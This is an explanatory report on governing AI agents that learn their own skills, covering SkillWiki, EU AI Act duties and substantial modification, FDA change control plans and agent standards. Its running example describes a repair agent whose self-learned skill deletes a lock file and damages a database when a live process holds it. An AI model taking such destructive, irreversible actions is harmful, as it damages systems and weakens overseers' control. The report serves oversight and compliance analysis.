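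SkillWiki's published results don't show how strict its review is. Huang and colleagues gave it 125 sources, of which 99 produced a candidate skill, and all 99 candidates became governed skills. The candidates may all have been good, but the test included none known to be bad. A second test followed one skill through every stage from creation to archiving, which shows that the stages work but not that the decisions are right. Huang and colleagues leave to later research how SkillWiki affects agents' performance and how stable such a library is over time.

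### The EU AI Act and systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI used for listed purposes in areas that the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for the high-risk duties in July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

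The repair agent is probably not high-risk. Clearing failed deployments is not a listed purpose, although the agent could count as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure. The Omnibus narrowed that term to components whose intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended solely for automation, efficiency or convenience does not qualify. Most companies with such an agent could therefore admit skills without any of the duties below.

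Suppose instead that the company runs an electricity network and the agent restores the software that warns staff of dangerous faults. The agent could well be high-risk, and several duties would apply to what it learns.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its life. One purpose is to help identify situations that may lead to a *substantial modification*, the Act's term for a change that calls for a new assessment. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A learned skill can stay in use for years, so a company that keeps them only that long could lose the evidence for a skill its agents still follow. The log should also include changes to the skill library, because a list of the agent's actions alone would not show when its skills changed.

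Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The lock-file agent has this kind of feedback loop, because each deletion that leads to a completed deployment produces another trace in favour of deletion. The Act does not prescribe a method for addressing the risk.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system and be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. It does not require a person to approve each thing the system learns, so admitting skills automatically is not unlawful in itself. The provider would still have to show that oversight works.

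### Substantial modification and planned changes

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) analyses when a change requires a new assessment. The paper comes from the think tank CERRE and had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

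The modified system then counts as new and has to go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires this whether the system goes to new customers or stays with its current user.

The same article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that such changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A provider who describes the planned learning broadly will need fewer new assessments, but has to show at the outset that everything the description covers is acceptable.

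The Blue Guide, older EU guidance on product rules, partly clarifies what counts as a substantial change to a product. In Schnurr's summary, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. A new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect, so it may be less work than it sounds.

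### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve changes to medical devices in advance. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to accept a *predetermined change control plan* for a device, and the agency's final guidance of December 2024 explains how to write one for devices that use AI. For example, a plan could cover retraining a program that looks for signs of disease in chest scans so that it works with another brand of scanner.

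1. The manufacturer describes the specific change it intends to make. The program must keep its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol that states which data it will collect, how it will retrain the program, which tests the new version has to pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each planned change, including how the changes affect one another and what they do together.
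4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device.
5. When the time comes, the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, the manufacturer does not release it. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

The manufacturer thus chooses the tests and the pass marks before it sees the results, and a regulator examines them. Most companies that admit learned skills have neither safeguard. An electricity company could write a similar plan for its repair agent:

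| Part of the plan | What it could say about the repair agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New skills for retrying, waiting and cleaning up after failed deployments, with existing tools and permissions |
| Protocol | Held-out failures that include a live process, fixed pass marks, a person's approval for any skill that deletes, and a trial with one team |
| Impact assessment | What a wrong deletion could damage, and what happens when the agent combines the new skill with others |
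| Outside the plan | Skills that need new permissions, edit a database directly or serve another purpose |
| Withdrawal | Suspension, or a return to an earlier version, at any time |

The precedent is an imperfect fit because the FDA expects a manufacturer to know what it intends to change, whereas an agent writes skills that nobody has thought of yet. A plan that said only that the agent will learn useful procedures would give a regulator nothing to test. The plan above limits the kind of skill and how the company tests it but leaves its content open, which allows more than the scanner example does.

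Even a change within an approved plan can cause problems in other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and others use that rating to advise on anaesthetics and set alarm thresholds. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also changes what its scores mean. The later systems, though unchanged, may then work outside the range for which they were tested. The same can happen when an agent revises a skill that other skills call.

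### What the standards for agents add

Several public bodies and industry groups have published voluntary guidance on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, and define points at which a person must approve the agent's actions, such as before an irreversible one. A company could also require approval before it admits a skill for shared use.

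OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has separate entries in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for "memory and context poisoning" and for the supply chain, meaning components that come from outside. The lock-file skill fits neither entry well, because it came from the agent's own work and nobody tampered with it. A company that used the list as its only checklist could overlook the skill.

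The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It focuses mainly on agents' security, their ability to work with one another, and ways to verify their identity and permissions. Verifying these would help establish which agent wrote a skill and who approved it, but not whether the skill is correct.

The Agent Skills format is also becoming a shared standard. Chalef and colleagues report that Anthropic donated it in October 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. They point out that the format defines how to package and load a skill, but not how to learn, verify or govern one. Two companies can therefore exchange a skill file without the evidence behind it or the name of the person who approved it.

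### Is the lock-file skill a substantial modification?

The answer is no for the ordinary repair agent, because the rule applies only to high-risk systems. For the electricity company's agent, there are serious arguments for both yes and no.

One argument against a new assessment is that the agent's purpose has not changed, since it repaired deployments before it learned the skill and still does. It has no new tools or permissions, and it could already delete the lock file. If the provider described the learning of repair procedures in the original documentation, the exception for planned changes seems to apply. Also, if every skill required a new assessment, an agent that proposes 200 a week could not lawfully learn at all, and the Act's exception for continued learning would have little point.

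On the other hand, the definition depends on a change's effects, not its size. The skill creates a risk that the agent will interrupt a live process, which the original risk assessment may not have considered. The exception covers changes that the provider determined in advance, and it is hard to say that a provider determined a rule that nobody had thought of. If a general statement that the agent will learn were enough, the exception would cover almost everything the agent learns. An agent with 1,000 new skills may also behave very differently from the one that passed the assessment, even if no single skill made much difference.

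The second argument seems stronger for the skill as the agent first wrote it, unless the plan had set limits and tests for such skills. With a plan like the one in the table, the live-process test would have kept the first version out, and a repaired version that passed could reasonably count as a planned change. But a company whose plan lacked that test would not have known it was going beyond its risk assessment when it admitted the skill, and would have found out from the damaged database.

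No authority has settled this. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification, and the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing guidance for medical devices does. For learned skills, the most useful addition to such a list would be how specific a provider's description of future learning has to be.

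It is also unclear who would be responsible. If someone other than the original provider makes a substantial modification, that party becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. But if a supplier sells the agent, a customer runs it and the agent writes the skill, it is debatable who made the change. Schnurr finds a similar gap where an agent ends up in a high-risk use that nobody chose, and notes that the Act's rule on changes of purpose does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

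The same question affects agents already in use. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already in service when the new duties start to apply is generally subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act's recitals treat such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An agent put into service in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules until something it learned counted as a significant change, which gives its provider a reason to describe each new skill as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

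Removing a skill also changes the system. Schnurr's list of changes that could affect compliance includes unlearning and replacing safeguards. A company should therefore describe in its original documentation how it suspends a skill and returns to an earlier version. An engineer who discovers the lock-file fault at night can then switch the skill off without first asking whether that requires a new assessment.
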